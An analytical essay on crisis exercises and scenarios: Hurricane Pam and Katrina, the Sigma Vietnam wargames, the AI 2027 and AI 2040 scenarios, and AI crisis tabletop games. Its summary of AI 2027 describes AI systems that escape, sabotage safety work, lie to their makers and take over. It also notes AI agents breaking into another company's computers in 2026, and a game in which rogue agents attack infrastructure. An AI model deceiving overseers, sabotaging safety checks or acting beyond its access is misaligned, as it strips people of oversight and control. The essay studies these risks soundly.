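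The workshop in July 2005 came closest to preventing the failures during Hurricane Katrina a month later. A 2002 study had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The participants calculated that they needed 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. Joseph Matthews, the head of the city's emergency office, told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers, and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The workshop's notes described the transport planning as "less than 10% done".

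IEM hurriedly sent FEMA a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived. Senate investigators found that no level of government had arranged the buses.

### Pam and Katrina compared

Madhu Beriwal, IEM's president, compared the two storms for the Senate in January 2006. The table uses figures from Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*.

| | Pam (forecast) | Katrina (result) |
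|---|---|---|
| Storm | Slow-moving, Category 3 of 5 | Faster-moving, Category 3 |
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | Levees broke |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 people | About 60,000 people |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Medical facilities | 15% of hospitals affected in 13 parishes | All affected in New Orleans |
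| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100 by January 2006, with over 3,000 missing |

Beriwal's company, IEM, had made the forecast and she chose what to compare, but she included figures that the company got wrong. The forecast closely matched the flooding and the damage to buildings, but it was much too mild for hospitals.

The federal players who doubted the forecast of deaths were right, because it was more than 50 times too high. Beriwal attributes the difference to the evacuation, but that can explain only part of it. Pam's planners assumed that 64 per cent of 1.9 million people would stay and that about one in 20 of them would die. At that rate, between 10,000 and 19,000 of the 10 to 20 per cent who stayed for Katrina would have died. The actual toll was less than half the lower figure, even if everyone still missing is counted as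 dead.

Pam also made an important mistake by assuming that water would come over the levees rather than through them. The flood would be just as deep either way, so the mistake hardly mattered to rescuers. But it meant that the players never asked whether the levees were sound, and because the exercise dealt only with what to do after a flood, it could not show how to prevent one.

The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* found that officials had recognised the danger, but that "implementation of lessons learned from Hurricane Pam was incomplete". It also found that the governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before Katrina's landfall but delayed the mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before. Under the timetable from the July workshop, the buses should have been waiting for more than a day by then.

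### What responders used

On the morning of 27 August, as Katrina approached, FEMA staff warned in their briefing slides that the real storm would be worse than the Pam exercise. Michael Brown, the agency's director, later told investigators that "the Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere". Staff on the night shift of 28 August searched the plan and found that nobody had yet done some of the jobs it assigned to federal agencies.

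Some of the plan worked. The players had invented a "lily-pad" method of rescue, in which crews would leave people on the nearest high ground and go straight back for more, while others moved the survivors to temporary medical stations. Rescuers did this after Katrina and saved thousands of people. The players had chosen three universities for the stations, and officials opened stations at two of them. Beriwal says that almost 100,000 people passed through two stations. The players had also noticed that Louisiana had no plan for schooling displaced children, and they had started to write one before Katrina displaced more than 247,000 pupils.

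According to the Senate chapter, crews using the lily-pad method put people down on dry ground, but the buses meant to collect them were missing. Some people stayed there for days without food or water.

Beriwal also gives Pam some credit for the high evacuation rate, arguing that officials surely had its predicted death toll in mind. This is possible, but FEMA had cut evacuation from the exercise, and Beriwal names the accurate weather forecasts and the news coverage as major causes.

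It is hard to know how much worse the response would have been without Pam. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, thought it "would not have even gone as well as it did", but he had helped fund the exercise, and Beriwal had a company to defend. Still, medical stations were set up at sites the players had picked in advance, and that specific match is better evidence than anyone's general impression. Few exercises can be shown to have had even this much effect on the result of a real disaster.

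### Sigma II-64

Unlike most of Pam's players, those in Sigma II-64, a wargame about Vietnam that the Pentagon held in September 1964, could not say that others were in charge. They included McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. A note in the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* records that he agreed to take part. The institution, a research centre at Stanford University that holds many of the papers, also lists Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the players in the Sigma series.

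When the Sigma games were played in 1964, the United States had military advisers in South Vietnam but had not begun sustained bombing of the North or sent in combat units. The games explored what would happen if it did. Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, described one of them two decades later. In that game, the North Vietnamese responded to American pressure by sending more troops south, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press cutting in the CIA's files. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reports that the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse state than ever. Johnson may have been describing Sigma I-64, held in April, rather than the September game, but both tested escalation and neither produced a quick American victory.

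The Hoover Institution says the games even predicted the dates on which the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land marines at Da Nang, both of which happened in March 1965. The people writing and playing the games worked for the government that would make those decisions, so they were in a good position to guess when it would act. Predicting how North Vietnam would respond was much harder and more useful.

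The games influenced some officials, according to War on the Rocks, although the *Los Angeles Times* wrote of a prescient report "falling on deaf ears". CIA director John McCone and undersecretary of state George Ball both recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing and escalation. Officials at the State Department and the National Security Council used evidence from the game in their discussions. But LeMay, Bundy and defense secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless and biased, and one complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power. Nobody has found evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

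Officials argued about Sigma II-64 rather than ignoring it, and the people who disliked its result won. Events proved them wrong about Vietnam, but their objection was reasonable in 1964. Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes the April game as using free adjudication, in which umpires decide the results of each move by judgement rather than by fixed rules. If the September game worked the same way, its umpires had to decide how much bombing would hurt North Vietnam. Officials disagreed about that question, so LeMay could have accepted every move in the game and still rejected the outcome.

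### Why officials did not act

Lack of money explains why Pam came so late. FEMA eventually committed more than $1.5 million to it, a tiny sum compared with Katrina's estimated losses of $80 billion. The Senate committee also put some of the blame on the state. Its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, says Louisiana should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding. Money is a weaker explanation for the problem with the buses, because New Orleans had already reserved some and mainly struggled to find drivers.

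Lack of time may have mattered as much. Beriwal estimated that writing a plan, training people to use it and testing it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years. Katrina hit 13 months after the first workshop, before anyone had trained on the Pam plan.

Divided responsibility did more harm. Fairley told the Senate that the workshops assigned jobs according to existing laws and did not try to change who had authority over what. This avoided conflict at the workshops, but it let participants leave with different ideas of what they had agreed. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, treated the plan as a contract. He expected federal food and water within two or three days and said that substantial help took 11 days. Scott Wells, a senior FEMA official in Louisiana, complained that the state had not written the detailed plans it had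 promised. Beriwal thought that state and local officials were supposed to turn the draft into working plans. According to CBS News, the plan called for federal agencies to send help before the state asked for it, but the government never put that into effect. White House officials instead said that Louisiana had not given FEMA full control.

The rank of the players is also a weak explanation for why these exercises changed little. Fontenot had invited the people who would do the work rather than their bosses, because he thought plans written without them were often unusable. They could design a bus timetable but had no authority to order the buses. Brown said he was "almost sure" that the results had not gone to the White House, according to the Sun Journal. But the White House already knew about the danger from the briefing in November 2003, and additional views published with the Senate's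 report criticise it for failing to act on what it knew. Sigma II-64 is stronger evidence against blaming rank, because some of the most powerful officials in the country played and the policy did not change.

Sigma II-64 failed mainly because its result contradicted what influential officials already believed. Pam did not face that problem, since nobody in Louisiana or Washington opposed rescuing people stranded by a flood, and FEMA's director became more interested in catastrophes after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Acting on Pam's lessons, like the unfinished lessons of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, required dozens of agencies to do dull work that none of them opposed. A powerful supporter might have helped with that, but would not have been enough in 1964, when the powerful officials were the ones who needed persuading.

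### Remembering the games that came true

These two cases are famous because the events happened, which makes exercises look better at prediction than they are. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* mentions that the government usually held three or four games a year for senior or cabinet-level officials, in addition to games for lower ranks. Most people have heard of none of them. Some must have shown crises that never came, or policies failing that later succeeded, so an official in 1964 who believed every game would have prepared for several wars that did not happen.

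FEMA had listed 25 possible disasters, and its May 2004 contract with IEM covered planning for a major earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, as well as Hurricane Pam. No such earthquake has happened since, so few people ask whether officials followed up on that planning. To measure how well exercises predict real events, researchers would have to score every exercise, including those about disasters that never happened.

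Officials should have acted on Pam even without hindsight. FEMA had chosen a New Orleans hurricane as the first disaster on its list to study, and planners had been warning about one since 1999. Officials could have seen that the city needed bus drivers without knowing that Katrina would come in 2005. The Vietnam games were different, because nobody could have known in advance which side's view of air power was right.

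People also remember the lessons that officials neglected better than the ones they applied. The buses are much better known than Louisiana's scheme for turning inbound motorway lanes into extra lanes out of the city, which the state revised after Pam and earlier hurricanes. About 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before Katrina, and federal, state and local officials agreed that the scheme had worked.

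## AI 2027 and other written AI scenarios

Unlike the players in Sigma II-64 and Hurricane Pam, readers of a written scenario do not have to decide anything. Yet the best-known imagined crisis about artificial intelligence is a written one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems overtake the people who built them. In one of its two endings, the systems kill almost everyone. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, has said he read it.

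Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. His co-authors were the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group in Washington; the Harvard student Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander.

### Building the scenario

AI 2027 was written one period at a time. The first period ran up to mid-2025, and each later one was written by asking what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. The whole story was then scrapped and restarted several times.

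For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months since. AI 2027 projected that if the doubling kept getting faster, AI systems could by March 2027 reliably do programming jobs that would take a person years.

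Trends are less useful for 2027 because by then AI systems in the story are doing the research that produces better AI systems, so the authors had to guess more. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology. Dark Winter's designers wrote a script and watched how the players reacted to it, whereas the AI Futures Project used its exercises to help write the script for *AI 2027*. The authors found that running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI.

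AI 2027 is concrete for several reasons. The heads of the leading AI companies were predicting artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within five years, but hardly anyone had described a plausible path to it. Writing out a whole path makes the writers notice questions they would otherwise miss, much as the American military learns from gaming a war over Taiwan. It also lets people check years later who was right. The writers offered prizes to critics who wrote better scenarios.

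In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, calls those predictions "shockingly accurate".

Alexander's job was to make the new scenario enjoyable. When the writer Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo in an interview about the complaint that it was just science fiction, he said that Alexander had rewritten it several times to be more engaging, but that the events were the team's best guess at what would really happen.

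### The story up to October 2027

The main character is OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American firm is ahead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

- **Mid-2025:** Companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, but the agents are unreliable.
- **Late 2025:** OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and develops Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research.
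- **Early 2026:** With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without it.
- **Mid-2026:** The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant.
- **Late 2026:** Junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.
- **January 2027:** Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. The safety team finds that it might be able to survive on its own if it escaped.
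- **February:** China steals Agent-2. The president orders cyberattacks in return, and they do little damage.
- **March:** Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.
- **April:** The safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.
- **June:** Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful left to contribute.
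- **July:** OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.
- **August:** The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like.
- **September:** Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work.
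- **October:** A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's managers, which has to decide whether to keep using it.

### Two endings

The committee votes six to four in both endings of AI 2027. In the ending written first, it votes to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it and gives such good advice that officials trust the successor with more and more. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that in fact serves their own interests. In mid-2030 the AI that results from the treaty decides people are in the way and releases biological weapons.

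In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read. Meanwhile, the president forces OpenBrain's American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 per cent.

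The AI Futures Project wrote this second version to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point, but it is not very hopeful. Humans stay in charge, though in practice those humans are a committee of technology executives and government officials. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

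### What Vance said

Rodriguez and Cox also report that millions of people have read the scenario. Few policy papers reach that many readers, though far more people watched *The Day After*.

The best evidence that AI 2027 reached someone powerful comes from two podcast interviews that Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, held in May 2025. The first was with Kokotajlo, and *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) presented him as forecasting total domination by AI in 2027. Later that month Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who talked about a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account was safe. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* quotes Vance as saying "I'm worried about this stuff" and then that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the podcast.

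Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

This is better evidence than exists for most of the films and novels, because Vance brought up the scenario himself, unprompted, within two months of its publication. But it shows only that he had read the scenario and was worried, and he might have been worried already. His tone in May was different from February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, but a new vice president could have had many briefings about AI in those three months.

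Neither Vance nor anyone else in the administration seems to have cited the scenario as a reason for a decision. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the Trump administration in July 2026 as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety. That was 15 months after the scenario came out, and real incidents involving AI systems that had occurred by then are a simpler explanation for the change.

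### A warning about AI or about China

Some readers think the scenario backfired. One critic argued online that most people take it as a recommendation, whatever the intent, and come away worried about China rather than unsafe AI. On this view, Vance's answer proves this, because the scenario was supposed to make a pause look sensible, but he worried that a pause would help China.

Another reader replied that this was uncharitable, arguing that American policy makers had seen every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as even conceivable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI as thezvi, praised Vance's "remarkably good thoughts" on the subject in *AI #117*. Mowshowitz had commented on a draft of the scenario and played the authors' wargame version of it, so he was not a neutral judge.

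AI 2027 is firmly against racing. In the ending where everyone dies, China is desperate for a slowdown and offers unprecedented concessions, and OpenBrain's managers ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. But a reader could easily remember other parts, and someone who already thought of AI as an arms race would find plenty to agree with. Chinese spies steal the most important invention in the world, and China is never more than a few months behind. Even in the ending where people survive, diplomats discuss a deal with China in December 2027 and get nowhere, and America responds by tightening its export controls.

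That is probably what happened with Vance. Douthat's question referred to reasons Vance had already given about an arms race, so Vance had brought up China before anyone asked him about a pause. Reagan likewise drew a conclusion from *The Day After* that he already held. The critic is right that the scenario did not change how Vance thought about China, but that doesn't mean the scenario gave him the idea.

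### How the predictions have held up

In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, one of the authors, credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would take off in early 2026, when OpenBrain is using them to speed up its research in the story. The authors have admitted one clear miss, which is that OpenBrain dominates the American industry. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. The project wrote a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it.

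AI 2027 is named for the single most likely year in its authors' forecasts, but they thought the decisive advances would probably come later. Lifland's median date for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. In July 2025 the authors moved their median later by a year and a half. That December they replaced one of their graphs because they had drawn its curve incorrectly.

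METR's measurements allow a rougher check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) estimates that one of the strongest systems of early 2026 could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time for this task length at between four and four and a half months. If it stays at four, three more doublings by March 2027 would give 128 hours, or about three working weeks. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours by then would take seven doublings. The 16 hours is a minimum because METR's tests are unreliable beyond that length, so the true figure could be much higher. But the trend would have to speed up sharply to match the story.

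The authors expected the doublings to speed up, and a forecast of that kind is very sensitive to how quickly they do. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the curve goes to infinity in 40 months. If each takes 5 per cent less, it takes 80 months. A few years of data are hardly enough to distinguish between the two rates.

Reviewers had doubts about the method from the start, as Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in a podcast recorded to answer them. In any detailed scenario, each added event makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. People who judge the fuller story to be more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.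 Kokotajlo and his co-authors know this, and write that theirs is one of many possible futures. They also thought that the central events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

So far, people have mostly been able to grade the scenario's easier, near-term predictions. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. Its most important claims, about an AI that deceives its makers and a government that lets it, concern 2027 and later.

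### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as the least bad plan it knows of. In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments step in and delay it until 2040. *AI 2027* had put its arrival in December 2027, so the group's date for superintelligence without intervention has moved back by at least two years.

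The plan depends on a deal between the two governments that each can verify. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly, in view of one another. They would publish everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo told Axios. The extra ten years would give people time to learn how to control such systems and to spread the power they bring. The world economy would still expand about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to the plan's economic model.

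Lawfare, the national security publication, described the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a proposal by writing out in detail how it would work. A scenario has to describe events that policy papers usually leave out, such as what happens in year three of an agreement when one side suspects the other of cheating.

Many readers admired the detail of AI 2027 but doubted its politics. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it a work of fantasy, though hopefully a useful one, because it assumes that America makes only good decisions. The commenter wondered who could strike the deal it describes, given that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. Another reader, who thought it the most detailed scenario analysis they had ever seen, objected that it assumes that by 2028 American leaders will think about AI the way safety researchers do, yet still leave it in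 private hands. This reader argued that a politician who believed these companies were building something so dangerous would take them over, and that voters who dislike the companies would cheer.

This objection is hard to answer, and AI 2027 itself supports it in part. In its slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, the law the reader had in mind, to merge the companies' computing power. A third reader asked who such scenarios are for, since politicians neither know nor care about some of the ideas in them.

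Kokotajlo told Axios that even when an audience probably won't listen, "we think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good."

### The essay that may have moved share prices

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as if looking back from June 2028. In the essay, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who stop spending. *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026) describes how the profits go to the owners of computing power while the rest of the economy collapses. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls to 3,500.

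The next day the Dow Jones index, which follows 30 large companies, lost more than 800 points, and only 27 per cent of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the "primary reason", while noting that the authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that the fall "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

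The evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than Bloomberg's. The timing fits, because the essay spread among traders over the weekend and on the Monday. But TheStreet Pro, whose columnist also blamed fear of AI, noted that the financial media spent most of that day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. Investors were also nervous about AI before the essay appeared. On 13 February, Fortune had reported a global fall in shares "as AI fear grips markets", and three days later it explained how a trillion dollars had vanished from technology companies. Share prices alone don't show why investors sold, so a stronger test would be whether the kinds of company the essay identified as losers fell further that day than similar companies it didn't.

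An essay can also move prices without convincing anybody. A trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell if other traders seem likely to believe it. A price move can therefore show that an essay got attention without showing that it changed what investors thought about 2028.

Economists at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a rebuttal. They thought the real crisis was ignorance of basic economics, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini's founder said he would not have released the essay for free if he had known it could affect the market, according to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026), a brief news item that cites no source.

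Even if the essay did cause part of the fall, that is poor evidence of how a scenario could affect a government. An investor frightened by a story can sell shares alone within seconds and buy them back days later, but a vice president who takes one seriously has to persuade Congress, the armed forces and possibly the Chinese government.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

A story about 2027 can easily look like a forecast, a warning and a recommendation at once, because it reads the same whether its author expects the events, dreads them or wants them. A forecast is right if the events happen, whereas a warning succeeds if people heed it and prevent them. A recommendation can be excellent even if nobody follows it.

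*AI 2027* states that its goal is accuracy and that the scenario is not "a recommendation or exhortation". It is also meant to help steer the world towards a better future, and it favours the choice to slow down. These aims conflict when the scenario is graded. If governments read it, became alarmed and made AI companies slow down, then by 2028 it would look like a bad forecast, and its success as a warning would be almost impossible to prove.

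Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction exists to entertain or prove a point, but that he was trying to guess what would happen. He admitted that AI 2027 did entertain people and make them think everyone might die. Inference Magazine recommends reading it both as a careful forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. Citrini's readers treated an explicit thought experiment as a prediction and traded on it, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Kokotajlo.

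*AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the office that advises British ministers on science, describes five contrasting futures, which its staff built by combining six uncertainties in different ways. They left out anything the British government might do, so that officials could try their own policies in each future. They also wrote that the real world would include parts of several. The five futures are duller than *AI 2027* and hard to mistake for predictions, but it is also hard to imagine a vice president bringing one up on a podcast, as happened with *AI 2027*.

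## AI crisis games and the real incidents of 2026

Players in an AI crisis game, unlike readers of *AI 2027*, have to advise an imaginary president, often without knowing who or what caused the crisis. Researchers and governments have run dozens of these games since 2020. In July 2026 something similar happened when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The incident makes it possible to compare a game with a real case, and to check whether anything companies and governments did afterwards came from a game.

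### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND, the research organisation where Willis Ware worked when he warned about computer networks, calls its method "Day After". Its researchers first developed the method for other defence problems. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe how they adapted it to AI:

1. RAND invites ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge. They do not have to prepare.
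2. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who recommend a response to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Players speak for their department but need not imitate anyone who has held the job.
3. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, using intelligence reports and public information. Apart from the crisis, the world is much as it is today.
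4. The players ask questions, discuss what they want to achieve, consider options that their imaginary staff have prepared and recommend a course of action.
5. In the second turn the story moves forward and the expert gives them new facts, which usually make things worse. The players discuss what to do again.
6. The facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards and ask what could have prevented the crisis.
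7. Notetakers record the discussion. After several runs, RAND analysts compare the notes and list the questions on which decisions depended, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wanted ready.

The game takes two hours. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so players get the same news in the second turn whatever they recommended in the first, and they never learn whether their advice would have worked.

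Smith and colleagues expect the American government's policy on advanced AI to develop through crises more than through early action, and they want plans to be ready when a crisis comes. This aim is more modest than frightening officials into acting early, and probably more realistic.

### Who has played

Intelligence Rising is one of the oldest AI crisis games. Academics at Oxford and Cambridge began testing early versions in 2017. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all racing to build a transformative AI. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. The facilitator then decides what happens. The players' choices change the story, so the game resembles a wargame more than RAND's exercises do.

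*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already worry a great deal about AI. The other 38 groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. These groups usually had eight to 12 players. Clients paid for 22 of the games. The paper has no category for government, though it lists three groups as "other".

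The same events kept happening in the games. Teams stole each other's AI systems or research secrets. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety and often neglected it in private. Governments reacted slowly, and rivals seldom cooperated unless a government forced them to.

These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided each turn's outcome and helped write the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They admit that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, so the finding that AI races are dangerous partly reflects their own beliefs about how the world works, and they were already worried about races.

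On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants discussed, which ranged from AI that hardly improves by 2030 to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

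Their report, published in 2026, recommends that nobody build artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. A government office co-hosted the workshop that produced the report, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant, so the report does not show that Canadian officials agreed.

The European games had the most consistently senior players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three of them, one each for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each game, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had funded and promoted an AI model called FlowGPT,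 which criminals were using for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They disliked having to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. They also discussed how to use the attention, money and political will that the crisis had created to get lasting reforms. They expected a disaster to make reform possible, as Kingdon's theory says it can.

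In October and November 2026 RAND published at least four reports on its other games. One covers 26 games with five scenarios, including one about energy on the Korean peninsula. Another covers 17 games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. *Infinite Potential*, a report on "societal warfare", describes seven games in which China stirs up American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. The players in those seven games were former officials, law students, academics and RAND staff.

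RAND's November *Infinite Potential* report, on AI's economic and social effects, draws on 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026. Players included former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could destroy jobs faster than retraining and unemployment benefits could cope. They also noted that a government relying on income tax would have less money just as more people needed help. RAND recommends emergency spending powers that take effect automatically once job losses pass a set level.

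| Games | Number | Players | Who ran or paid for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–24 | 43 | Students, think tanks, AI companies and others | Clients paid for 22 |
| Canadian workshop, March 2025 | 1 | About 30 officials, researchers and industry staff | Privy Council Office and a think tank |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 4 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts | RAND, with gifts from donors |
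| German, Dutch and French cabinets, reported July 2026 | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila |
| Five scenarios, June 2025 to February 2026 | 26 | Not comparable | RAND, with gifts from donors |
| Societal warfare, June 2025 to April 2026 | 7 | Former officials, students, academics, RAND staff | RAND's own funds |
| Economic and social effects, April 2025 to May 2026 | 26 | Former officials, business and civil society leaders, analysts | RAND's own funds |

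Adding up the numbers in the table could overstate the total, because RAND may have counted some games in more than one report. For example, two of the reports use the same business and civil society scenario. The four reports from the autumn of 2026 cover at most 76 games. Even with 16 players each, that would be only about 1,200 seats, which is tiny compared with the audience for *The Day After*.

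Donors to RAND's work include Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, and Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the research on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Any influence would more likely be over which crises RAND makes games about.

### What the organisers measured

None of these organisers has published a comparison of what players thought, or would have decided, before and after a game. RAND's evidence is the notes from its games. For the November report, it used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from 26 games, and staff checked the result. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised that Lara Mani and others would publish an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's effect on its players.

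RAND's games allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because the facilitator asks players at the end to reconsider their first recommendations. But these recommendations are decisions within the scenario, and Smith and colleagues do not count how many players changed their minds. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that running the game made them much more worried about a race leading to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if other countries kept their autonomy. They are recalling their own views over years in which AI changed enormously.

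The lack of a survey matters for *Two Moonshots*, a RAND game that ran six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year. In the second, an American company says it has achieved it and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, while those who worried most about safety were open to an understanding with China. The players may have held these priorities before the game, or the game may have changed some minds. A five-minute questionnaire before the game would have helped to tell the difference, and at least one health exercise has already used one.

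RAND plans a more useful test. Smith and colleagues want to rerun the scenario but give the players something earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attacker. If the new groups made better decisions, that would suggest which preparations are worth paying for.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results on 22 October. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, but the third run had only one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues combine the results of the four runs, so it isn't clear whether officials saw the crisis differently from researchers.

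The game begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

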